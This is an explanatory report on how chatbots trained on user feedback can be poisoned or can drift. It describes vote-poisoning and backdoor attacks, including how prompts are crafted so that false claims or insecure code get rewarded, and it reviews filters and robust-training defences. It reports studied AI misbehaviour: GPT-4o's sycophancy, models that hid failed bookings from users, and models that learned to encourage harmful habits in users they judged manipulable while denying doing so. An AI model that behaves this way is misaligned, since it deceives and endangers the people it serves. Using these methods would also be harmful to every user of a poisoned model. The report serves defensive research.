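Both chatbots in the 2023 study are old and tiny compared with current commercial models. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same group, later tested LLaMA-2-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter Meta model that had already had safety training. The researchers put toxic exchanges directly into its training data, where they made up 30% of the total. The model gave toxic replies to 8.8% of toxic messages without the poison and to 50.8% with it. Filtering reduced this to 28.2% at best, using a classifier built from LLaMA-2-Chat itself. The rate was 29.0% with Perspective and 38.0% with OpenAI's moderation service.

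The filters did worse on harm that depends on context. The team poisoned 10% of another dataset with replies that agreed with abusive remarks, expressed biased opinions about a group, or ignored signs that a user was at risk. This raised the rate of toxic replies from 13.1% to 59.6%, and the three filters reduced it only to 44.1–53.0%. OpenAI's service caught 84% of the biased opinions but only 37% of the replies that ignored a user at risk, while Perspective caught 51% and 20%, respectively. An attacker needs to exploit only one such gap, which a filter's average detection rate can hide.

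LLaMA-2-Chat's extra size and safety training did not protect it consistently. Of the three undefended models in the study, it had the highest rate of toxic replies after ordinary abuse and the lowest after context-dependent abuse. It is a 2023 model, so the result is weak evidence of how a much larger current model would respond.

Cheruvu and colleagues then improved on exclusion by using the flagged examples. They replaced each flagged reply with a harmless one and trained on that, then used DPO to make the harmless version more likely and the toxic one less likely. For ordinary abuse, this cut LLaMA-2-Chat's rate of toxic replies to between 0.2% and 15.4%, depending on the filter and the type of replacement. Cursor's fix for invalid tool calls also used the bad examples in training instead of excluding them.

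The method still works with a poor filter, within limits. When the team lowered the filter's hit rate to 15% for biased opinions or for ignored risk, the toxic rate stayed close to the level without poison, but it was still 46% when they did this for agreement with abuse, the most common category. Under the adaptive attack from the 2023 study, the smaller chatbot gave toxic replies to 0.6% of toxic messages with this method, compared with 18.1% with the combined training and reply filters. The method also worked when an attacker with full access to the filter more than halved its hit rate. However, training took roughly twice as long, and the resulting chatbot was slightly worse at predicting ordinary replies.

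All of these filters look for offensive content, but poisoned data doesn't have to contain any. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 and several smaller models on harmless-looking replies that gave them a hidden liking for a chosen person, country or religion. None of the 11 data-cleaning methods they tested reliably removed it. Their attacker controls the replies in the training set, unlike a user who can only vote.

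Draganov and colleagues also found that the poison's share of the data determined its effect. They contrast this with earlier work by Souly and colleagues, in which the effect depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. If the number determines the effect, the formula above is too optimistic for a large provider, because adding honest conversations lowers the attacker's share without removing any of his examples.

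Some researchers change the training method instead of the data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies how to make DPO tolerate votes that an attacker has reversed. Most of the earlier work it lists on learning from a fixed set of preferences deals with random mistakes, which are easier to average out than deliberate ones.

### Honest users who trigger the filter

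In the formula, wrongful removal has little effect on the attacker's share. With e at 5% and r at 90%, raising f from 2% to 20% increases it only from 0.5% to 0.7%. Cheruvu and colleagues also saw little loss of quality when they used filtering alone. But their honest data came from paid workers chatting in assigned personas, who had little reason to discuss anything that would trigger a flag.

Real users do discuss such things, and f is only an average over all their conversations. Suppose 5% of honest conversations are about religion, and the filter wrongly flags 30% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. Then f is still about 2%, even though the developer has discarded nearly a third of the honest conversations about religion. Zo made a similar mistake when it refused even friendly conversations about the Qur'an, but its users could see the refusal. When a training filter makes the mistake,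 the user gets a normal reply, presses the thumbs button and never learns that the vote didn't count.

Filtering can remove the votes the developer most needs. If a user mentions self-harm, gets a careless reply and gives it a thumbs down, a filter triggered by the subject removes both the reply and the vote, so the chatbot isn't corrected on the kind of conversation it handled badly.

When attacks are rare, most of the conversations a filter excludes are honest. Suppose 5% of conversations are hostile, and the filter flags 90% of those and 2% of the honest ones. About 70% of the flagged conversations are then hostile. If the hostile share falls to 0.1% and the filter stays the same, that figure drops to about 4%. A developer who keeps a strict filter running between attacks could have staff check a random sample of the excluded conversations, broken down by topic and language, and relax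 the filter where mistakes are most common.

### Provoking flags on purpose

An attacker may want to keep other people's data out of the feedback loop. In a private chat, he can trigger flags only on his own conversation, which doesn't affect honest users. In an open forum, where several people talk to the chatbot in one thread, a single insult could make the developer discard the whole thread.

Dropping only the flagged exchange, as Weeks and colleagues did, limits this damage but gives up some protection. Suppose a filter catches 70% of abusive messages and a hostile user writes five of them in one conversation. If the filter's errors were independent, it would flag at least one of the five 99.8% of the time, so excluding whole conversations would remove nearly all the poison. In practice they are not independent, because wording that gets past the filter once will probably do so again.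 Excluding whole conversations also discards more honest ones. If the filter wrongly flags 2% of honest messages, about 10% of honest conversations with five user messages each would be lost.

A slower attack would exploit the filter. If the developer retrains the filter on conversations it has already flagged, the flags form a second feedback loop. Someone who wants the chatbot to stop learning from complaints about a company could keep mentioning that company in abusive messages until the filter treats the name as a sign of abuse. Neither Weeks and colleagues nor Cheruvu and colleagues tested this. The attack would be harder if the developer trained the filter on labels from paid reviewers instead of its own past flags, or set up an alert for sudden rises in the exclusion rate for one topic.

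### What OpenAI and Anthropic do with flagged and rated chats

Anthropic's terms let it train on flagged conversations for safety purposes. According to its help page *Is my data used for model training?*, those purposes include training models for its Safeguards team, even if the user has not allowed training. Anthropic's notice on training data lists flagged conversations alongside feedback and chats whose users opted in. The help page does not explain whether Anthropic excludes flagged chats from the data that shapes Claude's ordinary replies, or whether reviewers check the flags before it trains safety models on them.

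OpenAI's notice on how it uses data for training does not mention flagged conversations. In a separate FAQ, OpenAI says that authorised staff may look at users' content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether either company leaves flagged conversations out of training, or how often its filters are wrong.

OpenAI and Anthropic are clearer about ratings. Both may train on the entire conversation when a user rates a reply. Anthropic stores rated conversations for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID before using them, and does not combine the feedback with that user's other conversations.

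Removing the link protects privacy but makes scoring each user's trustworthiness, as Meta's researchers did with BlenderBot 3, harder. Anthropic could still check an account's record before removing the link, though it does not describe doing so. Without such a check, a developer has to judge each rated conversation by its content, and a toxicity filter can't detect a dishonest vote on a polite conversation.

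## Changing a model's claims with votes alone

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel and colleagues at MIT tested how far an attacker can change a model with prompts and votes alone. In multiple-choice tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on such votes often chose invented facts and false financial news over the correct alternative. In open-ended answers, it rarely repeated these falsehoods but did write insecure code.

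### Rewarding a reply when it appears

Suppose the attacker wants the model to claim that an animal he has made up really exists. If he asks about it directly, the model will normally say it doesn't know of the animal, so he has no false claim to reward. He therefore writes a prompt that makes the model about equally likely to give the false claim or an ordinary answer. He gives the false claim a thumbs up and the ordinary answer a thumbs down.

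A simplified model shows why equal chances work best. Treat the model as choosing between two replies, and let s be the gap between the scores it gives them. The probability of the wanted reply is then p = σ(s), where σ is the squeezing function from the DPO formula. An upvote makes training raise log p, and the slope of log p with respect to s is 1 − p. If p is already 0.99, the upvote barely moves the score. If p is 0.01, the upvote pushes hard, but the attacker needs about 100 attempts to get one. The average push per attempt is the chance of seeing the reply multiplied by the push it gives:

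p × (1 − p)

This equals 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Downvoting the ordinary answer adds the same amount, so the best value of p is still 0.5.

Hillel and colleagues also explain the choice by saying that they want r(x, y), the quantity at the centre of both KTO and DPO, to be near zero. But r is zero for every reply when training starts, because the model and its reference are still identical, so it can't distinguish a good attack prompt from a bad one, whereas p can.

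Models often follow such prompts. Qwen 2.5-7B produced the statement the attacker wanted 47% of the time. Zephyr-7B-beta, the main model in the study, did so 68% of the time, sometimes with extra text around it. GPT-5 produced it in 43% of 150 replies. The team did not train GPT-5 on any votes, so this result shows only that a much stronger model can also be prompted to produce a statement for the attacker to reward.

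The false claim must then carry over from the attacker's odd prompt to the plain question that other users will ask. In a stronger version of the attack, the attacker ends the prompt with that question, so that training links the claim to the question.

### What 200 poisoned examples changed

The team trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 examples, 200 from the simulated attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated replies. In the main test, they gave the model two statements, one false and one sound, and recorded which it preferred.

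Before the attack, the model chose the false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% when the attacker had added the plain question to his prompts. For false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

Random guessing between two options would give 50%. At 51%, therefore, the model had lost its preference for the sound answer, and at 65% and 80.7% it preferred the false one.

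Hillel and colleagues argue that the 34% starting rate for financial news makes their result conservative, because the attack had to overcome a model that was already uncertain. But that uncertainty could equally have made the attack easier, since the model had less to unlearn.

The third target was code. The attacker rewarded programs that fetch data from a website but switch off the check that the site is genuine, which lets someone else intercept the traffic. The model preferred the insecure version in 53% of two-option tests, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it wrote the flaw into 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks.

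None of this noticeably lowered the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, so a broad evaluation before release would probably have missed it.

### Where the effect was weak

The invented facts and false news rarely surfaced when the model answered in its own words. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of up to 5,000 examples, with as many as 2,000 (40%) poisoned, and the model still went back to its ordinary answers. In a preliminary run where half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the false claims appeared in only 16% of open-ended answers. The researchers expect the claims to appear more often with more poison.

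Preference tuning can teach a model false claims about invented animals. When the team put these claims directly into the training data as answers to plain questions, the model chose them in 97% of two-option tests and gave them in 93% of open-ended answers. Most of the drop in success when attackers can only vote therefore comes from having to teach the claim through a contrived prompt.

The result also depends on the form of the test. A two-option question gives the model the false statement and only one alternative, while an open-ended question leaves it to produce the statement from among everything it could write. The DPO experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* showed a similar gap.

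Insecure code may have avoided this problem because the model could already write the program both securely and insecurely. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting the balance between two learned behaviours is easier than introducing a new concept that conflicts with existing knowledge. If so, an attacker would do better to reinforce a bad behaviour the model already has than to invent a fact.

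The gap does not protect every system. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tested poisoned preference pairs on a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 80% of the time in one free-form task and 67% in another. With 8% of the pairs poisoned, the effect lasted through five passes over the training data.

The second weak result concerns the training method. Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO and describe the effects as "comparable to KTO", but the false claim appeared in 11% of two-option tests and 5% of open-ended answers. The wording is unclear, so the 11% may be a rise over the original model rather than a final rate, but either way it is far below the 51% and 65% that KTO produced. The experiment supports a small effect under DPO, but not the broader conclusion that the attack works about equally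 well whichever method a developer uses.

The training data were also tidier than a real attacker's would be. A script assembled the poisoned examples from prepared statements and assigned the votes. The team measured separately how often models produced the statement the attacker wanted. Zephyr's real replies sometimes contained other text, which training on them would have reinforced along with the false claim.

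The study did not test a commercial chatbot or any defence. It measured the model after only one round of training, so it does not show whether the false claims would survive the next update. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment, although several groups published related attacks and defences in 2026.

### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

Hillel and colleagues report that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, so millions of honest votes might not protect a large provider from a few hundred hostile ones. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, or about 1%, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time.

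They offer a plausible explanation. Each example nudges the weights in some direction during training. The poisoned examples all push towards the same claim, so their effects add up. Clean examples about recipes or algebra mostly push in unrelated directions and cancel little of it. Adding more of them makes training longer but leaves the total push towards the false claim about the same. (An average of a few numbers behaves differently, because every honest measurement pulls it back.)

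This explanation assumes that honest users are talking about other subjects. The clean examples came from a general dataset, and few of them probably concerned a stock market crash. On a live service, many people ask about the S&P 500, and their votes would push against the false claim. The attack's success may then depend on the attacker's share of the votes on that subject, though Hillel and colleagues did not test this. His 100 votes would be 1% of the total if honest users cast 9,900 on the same question, but they would be nearly all the votes about a small company that hardly anyone else asks about.

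Better evidence that numbers matter comes from other stages of training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied pretraining, in which a new model learns from a huge body of text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and included some documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

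The team found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example replies. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked.

Souly and colleagues did not test preference tuning, and their attacker can write the training text directly. Their attacks also rely on trigger phrases that almost never appear in clean data, so that data doesn't train the model to respond to them differently. The same applies to an invented animal's name, but not to a claim about a famous company, which clean data is likely to discuss.

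An earlier study, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), seemed to show that the share of poisoned ratings matters more. It assumed a dishonest rater who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to them, and marks the more harmful of two replies as better. The ratings train a reward model, which then scores the chatbot's replies during reinforcement learning. The attacker hopes the secret word will later make the chatbot answer any harmful request.

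Poisoning just 0.5% of the ratings (212) cut the reward model's accuracy at preferring the safe reply from about 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Its accuracy on ordinary conversations did not fall. But the final chatbot picked up the backdoor only when about 5% of the ratings (roughly 2,100) were false. Attacks limited to a single topic worked at 3%.

The second stage is harder to poison because the attacker does not rate the chatbot's replies there. For an attack to succeed, the chatbot must generate harmful replies by itself, and the reward model must score them highly enough to reinforce them. *LLM Hypnosis* trains the chatbot directly on the votes, so its results may not carry over to a provider that uses a reward model.

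Rando and Tramèr also tried two passes of reinforcement learning with 3% poison. The attack worked, but less well than with 5% poison and a single pass, even though the chatbot was trained on more poisoned prompts in total. They took this to suggest that the rate matters more than the absolute number. The evidence is thin, because a second pass only repeats old prompts. They also never changed the size of the dataset, so the number of poisoned ratings and their share always rose together.

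The same problem affects *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), which tested 22 models under DPO. One attack poisoned 3% of the data so that a trigger sentence would make the model mention a chosen company, politician or political issue. Averaged over four targets, the rate of such mentions rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. They were more vulnerable than smaller ones in the Qwen-2.5 family and less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family.

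Fu and colleagues call the relation between the poison's share and its effect log-linear. This could mean that each tenfold increase in the share adds the same amount, but their fitted equations describe a much steeper relation. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency of the target by a constant factor. For Llama-3-8b and the word "Tesla", the fit is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

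where f is how often the word appears and r is the poison's share. It puts f at about 79% when r is 5%, and at about 0.1% when r is 0.5%. On this curve, a filter that removes nine-tenths of the poison would remove almost all of its effect. The fits are looser for some other models and targets, and none can hold at high shares, because f cannot exceed 100%.

| Study | Kind of training | What the attacker supplies | Did the team vary the clean data separately? | Main result |
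|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Whole documents | Yes | 250 documents worked at every model size |
| Souly and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts and replies | Yes, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples | The number of poisoned examples mattered most |
| Hillel and colleagues | KTO | Prompts and votes | Yes, up to 10,000 examples | 100 examples gave 73% on two-option tests |
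| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Prompts and ratings | No | The chatbot picked up the backdoor at about 5% |
| Fu and colleagues | DPO | Edited replies or swapped preferences | No | The effect rose steeply with the share |

For preference tuning, the claim that the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share of the data rests on one study, which used at most 10,000 clean examples and a multiple-choice test. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a theoretical result by Nika and colleagues that suggests the opposite. A provider with millions of votes should not rely on genuine votes to dilute poisoned ones, but nobody has shown that 100 poisoned votes would be enough to change its chatbot.

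### Defences built into preference tuning

Some developers may prefer to change the training method, because they then don't need to identify the hostile users. Fu and colleagues compared five methods on Llama-2-7b, using an attack that made replies less helpful or less safe when a trigger was present. The average damage score was 30.0 with DPO. It was 28.6 with rDPO, a version of DPO designed to tolerate random labelling mistakes, so rDPO gave almost no protection against deliberate mislabelling. IPO, a variant less prone to overfitting, had the lowest score at 22.7. However, the model's behaviour without the trigger changed more under IPO than under the other methods, so IPO was not a clear improvement.

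*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes removing the comparisons that could do the most harm if someone had reversed them. Each pair gets a score:

impact = β ‖ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l)‖

Here ψ converts a prompt and reply into a list of numbers, and the double bars denote the distance between the two lists. The distance is the same whichever reply won the vote, so a dishonest voter cannot change it by reversing his vote. The developer removes the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of reversed votes he expects. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

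The researchers tested this on 160,000 comparisons and reversed 30% of them. They measured the distance between each trained model's preferences and those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker reversed the highest-impact pairs, removing those pairs cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Removal helped much less against an attacker who chose pairs to steer the model towards a particular target. Combining it with a penalty for moving away from the reference model gave a distance of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

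The mathematical guarantee covers only a simplified class of models, and it fails if the attacker reverses more than K votes. Setting K too high discards good data. If the attacker reverses fewer votes, the defence could reduce accuracy more than the attack does, which is a serious drawback for a provider that expects attacks to be rare.

The method is also poorly suited to the *LLM Hypnosis* attack. Thumbs votes on single replies don't come in pairs, so the impact score is undefined for them. Where a developer does collect pairs, a claim that an animal exists and a claim that it doesn't may use nearly the same words. The distance between them would then be small, so the defence would tend to keep the pair. The researchers did not test this case.

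*TPO* (2026) instead trains the model to do well even if the true preferences differ somewhat from the recorded ones. Its poisoning tests reverse between 10% and 40% of the training pairs in a small benchmark about emotions, then measure whether the model still ranks pairs of replies correctly. The open-ended results in *LLM Hypnosis* show that a model's rankings can differ greatly from what it writes, so a defence needs testing on both.

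### What exclusion and honest users can still do

A toxicity filter can't catch this attack, because a false report about interest rates contains no abuse. Searching for harmful content doesn't expose Rando and Tramèr's ratings attack either. Developers collect harmful requests to teach the chatbot to refuse them, so the poisoned requests don't stand out.

The developer would have to use other signs to decide which votes to exclude. In Hillel and colleagues' published examples of invented facts and false news, the prompt already contains the false statement and the reply repeats it. A developer could ignore votes on replies that mostly copy the user's prompt, but this would also discard some honest votes on tasks such as proofreading. An attacker might adapt by asking for the claim in different words. For code, the developer could run a security scanner over upvoted replies, which would find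 a disabled website check whatever the voter intended. False news is harder to screen automatically because a report of a market crash, for example, may be true that day.

The attack takes little effort. At the success rates measured for the three models, an attacker would need roughly 150 to 230 attempts to get 100 upvoted examples. Per-account limits would make the attacker spread these attempts over more accounts, but the total is small enough that a few accounts might be sufficient.

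Honest users protect the chatbot best on subjects they often discuss. On obscure subjects, where few of them vote against the attacker, the developer could add trusted examples whenever votes suddenly increase. Later updates may also help. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, though the speed depended on how they had planted it. In a feedback loop, however, the attacker can keep voting to renew the effect.

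The developer could also look for changed claims before each release. For every subject with an unusual number of votes, he could ask the old and new models the same plain questions and have someone check any answer that changed. He should include both open-ended and two-option questions, since a model that answers an open-ended question correctly may still choose the false claim when a user offers it.

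## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a loop that drifted without an attacker

Honest votes can also push a chatbot in a harmful direction. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The company withdrew the update within days. In two posts about the case, it said it suspected that ordinary users had contributed to the problem by giving a thumbs up to replies that agreed with them, and it alleged no attack.

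### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company watched how people used the new version and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This needed no retraining, so it quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

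OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, since many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many users the update had harmed.

### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score each reply on things such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the final model.

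The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose an honest correction scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the votes, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the votes have 10% of the weight, the correction scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.54. If they have 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. OpenAI has not published its real signals or weights.

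OpenAI was also cautious about the cause. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, three days later, called its explanation an early assessment and said that each of the changes "may have played a part". OpenAI has not published a test that repeated the training without the votes, so the votes are a likely contributor but not a proven cause.

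### How a mild preference for agreement grows

Independent evidence suggests that people reward agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of preference data that Anthropic collected. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

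Training can turn such a preference into a much stronger habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot with a reward model. In their idealised version, training multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

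new probability ∝ old probability × e^(k × reward)

Here k is the strength of the training pressure. Now suppose a user states a false belief and the model either agrees or corrects it. If all agreeing replies get one reward and all corrections another, the formula becomes

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(k × gap)

where the gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. If people prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Each unit of k then multiplies the odds by 1.5. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 27% of the time with k = 1, 66% with k = 5 and 94% with k = 10. Nobody in this example wanted a model that almost always agrees. It results from pushing hard on a preference that 40% of the comparisons went against.

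The result also depends on how often the model agreed with the false belief to begin with. A model that started at 1% would reach only 7% with k = 5. Shapira and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their general formula, in which the shift is close to zero when the original model is confident of its answer whatever the user believes. They also show that even when corrections score higher on average, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can make the model more sycophantic under strong pressure.

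In their experiments, gaps in favour of agreement were common and caused the model's behaviour to drift in every configuration they tried. They propose penalising agreement in the reward just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before training. A developer using this fix would need to detect agreement reliably and avoid penalising the model for agreeing with users who are right.

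It is less clear whether larger models are more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier studies in which sycophancy tended to increase with model size. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a comparison of 17 models in which greater size and training for reasoning made models more resistant to sycophancy, although preference-based training still made it worse.

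### The tests that passed and the warning that didn't count

Before the April release, OpenAI's automated test results in areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like the update.

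Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while and had people researching related problems, but its release checks didn't test for it. OpenAI had to weigh favourable numbers against the testers' vague warning. It released the update because users had reacted positively, and later called this "the wrong call".

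The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and thumbs votes were also the new reward signal in training. Users who reward agreement during training will probably reward it during the test too, so a larger test group would only have measured their approval more precisely. For the same reason, a staged release protects users only if the developer measures something at each stage that would expose the fault.

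OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. For some updates, it also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the model and give direct feedback before release. This could help because a volunteer can explain that a reply was pleasant but gave bad advice, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can't record.

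An abuse filter would not have flagged the votes behind this drift, because they were sincere. Scoring each user's trustworthiness would probably have failed too, since many honest people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. An attacker's votes for a more flattering chatbot would be hard to pick out because they would look like those users' votes. Because the agreeableness came from the model's weights, OpenAI needed a specific test to measure how much it had changed.

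### Training on users who can be manipulated

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues had shown in simulation that training on votes could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate each reply from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model on these with KTO, collected new conversations with it, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

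They tried four settings:

| Setting | What the user wants | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A ticket, room or table, though the booking tool always fails | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to do something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
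| Politics | An opinion on a political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, the trained model told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small hit of heroin was a great idea. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also learned it.

In these first runs, every simulated user gave good ratings to harmful replies. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth, so the team repeated the therapy runs with a mixture of users. When only 2% could be manipulated, the model still learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the manipulable users from notes like those that a chatbot with memory stores, which described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

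The model could also target manipulable users when the notes were less revealing. In a follow-up where half the users were manipulable, the model could tell the two groups apart only by their favourite colour, and it learned to target the users who liked red. In another, both groups started with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with manipulable users and 20% of those with the others.

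Choosing the best-rated conversations also favours the users who are easiest to please, so a small group can supply a large share of the training data. If all the conversations with the manipulable 2% of users landed in the top sixteenth, they would make up about a third of the thumbs-up examples.

The simulation has clear limits, since no real people took part, the booking tool always failed, and users in the advice setting enjoyed the harmful choice if they made it. Williams and colleagues argue that their result needs only a small minority of real users to vote this way. They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. Nobody has shown that the training caused those cases.

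### Why filters and safety data did little

The team then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried filtering with a simple instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point harm scale. In a fourth version, they used the removed conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

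In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. This is probably because training moves the model towards replies that get better ratings. If the more indulgent of two acceptable replies keeps getting the better rating, each round makes the model more indulgent, until it produces replies that the filter would have rejected.

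In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, so the model learned to discourage the user from booking instead, and the filter missed this. One user wanted a festival pass but was worried about reading subtitles. The model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first, without mentioning that the booking system had failed. The filter missed the harm even though the team had included in its instructions that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it counted as deception.

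Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much either. The team mixed in examples from two public datasets used to train models to be helpful and harmless. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the model learned most of the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 80% of its conversations with manipulable users, who make up 2% of the total, and never to anyone else. Its overall rate of harmful advice is 1.6%. The model would pass a release check that tolerates 2%, and it might even do better in an A/B test because the people it harms give it good ratings.

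A standard benchmark can miss the problem entirely because its questions don't include notes describing a gullible user. Williams and colleagues ran their models on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark, all of which give lower scores to better models.

| Model | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy when judging work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
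| Therapy, all users manipulable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% manipulable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better on these benchmarks than the original. Adding safety data improved the scores a great deal but left most of the harmful behaviour in place, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the fix had worked. Asking the model directly was no more reliable. A version trained with 10% manipulable users answered that recommending substance use was never excusable, but it recommended substance use when a user's notes suggested he would welcome it.

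Developers can't rely on breaking the results down by type of user, because a model can change its behaviour based on something as arbitrary as a favourite colour, and no list of groups will cover everything. They can also send the model the same message with different notes about the user and check whether its advice changes. Williams and colleagues did this with a man who kept losing his temper at work and at home. The model offered to help him manage his anger when the notes described him as independent, but when they described him as gullible, it told him to assert his dominance and said that his wife should be more submissive.

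The developer can also read a sample of the best-rated conversations from training, where this kind of behaviour should be most common. Outside testers can't do this without access to the company's data.

OpenAI noticed the GPT-4o update's sycophancy within days because it was widespread. A version that flattered only a few vulnerable users might have lasted much longer.

### Retraining every few hours

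Cursor's coding tools repeat this loop far more often than ChatGPT did. In the simplified reward that Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, uses to explain the autocompletion model, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

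The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that it will be accepted is above 25%. The version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and most of the gain came from showing fewer bad ones.

Cursor can release a new version of Composer, its coding assistant, every five hours. Before each release, it runs automated tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. It also used A/B tests to improve Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit stays in the code is a more demanding measure than a thumbs up, because the programmer has to keep working with the result.

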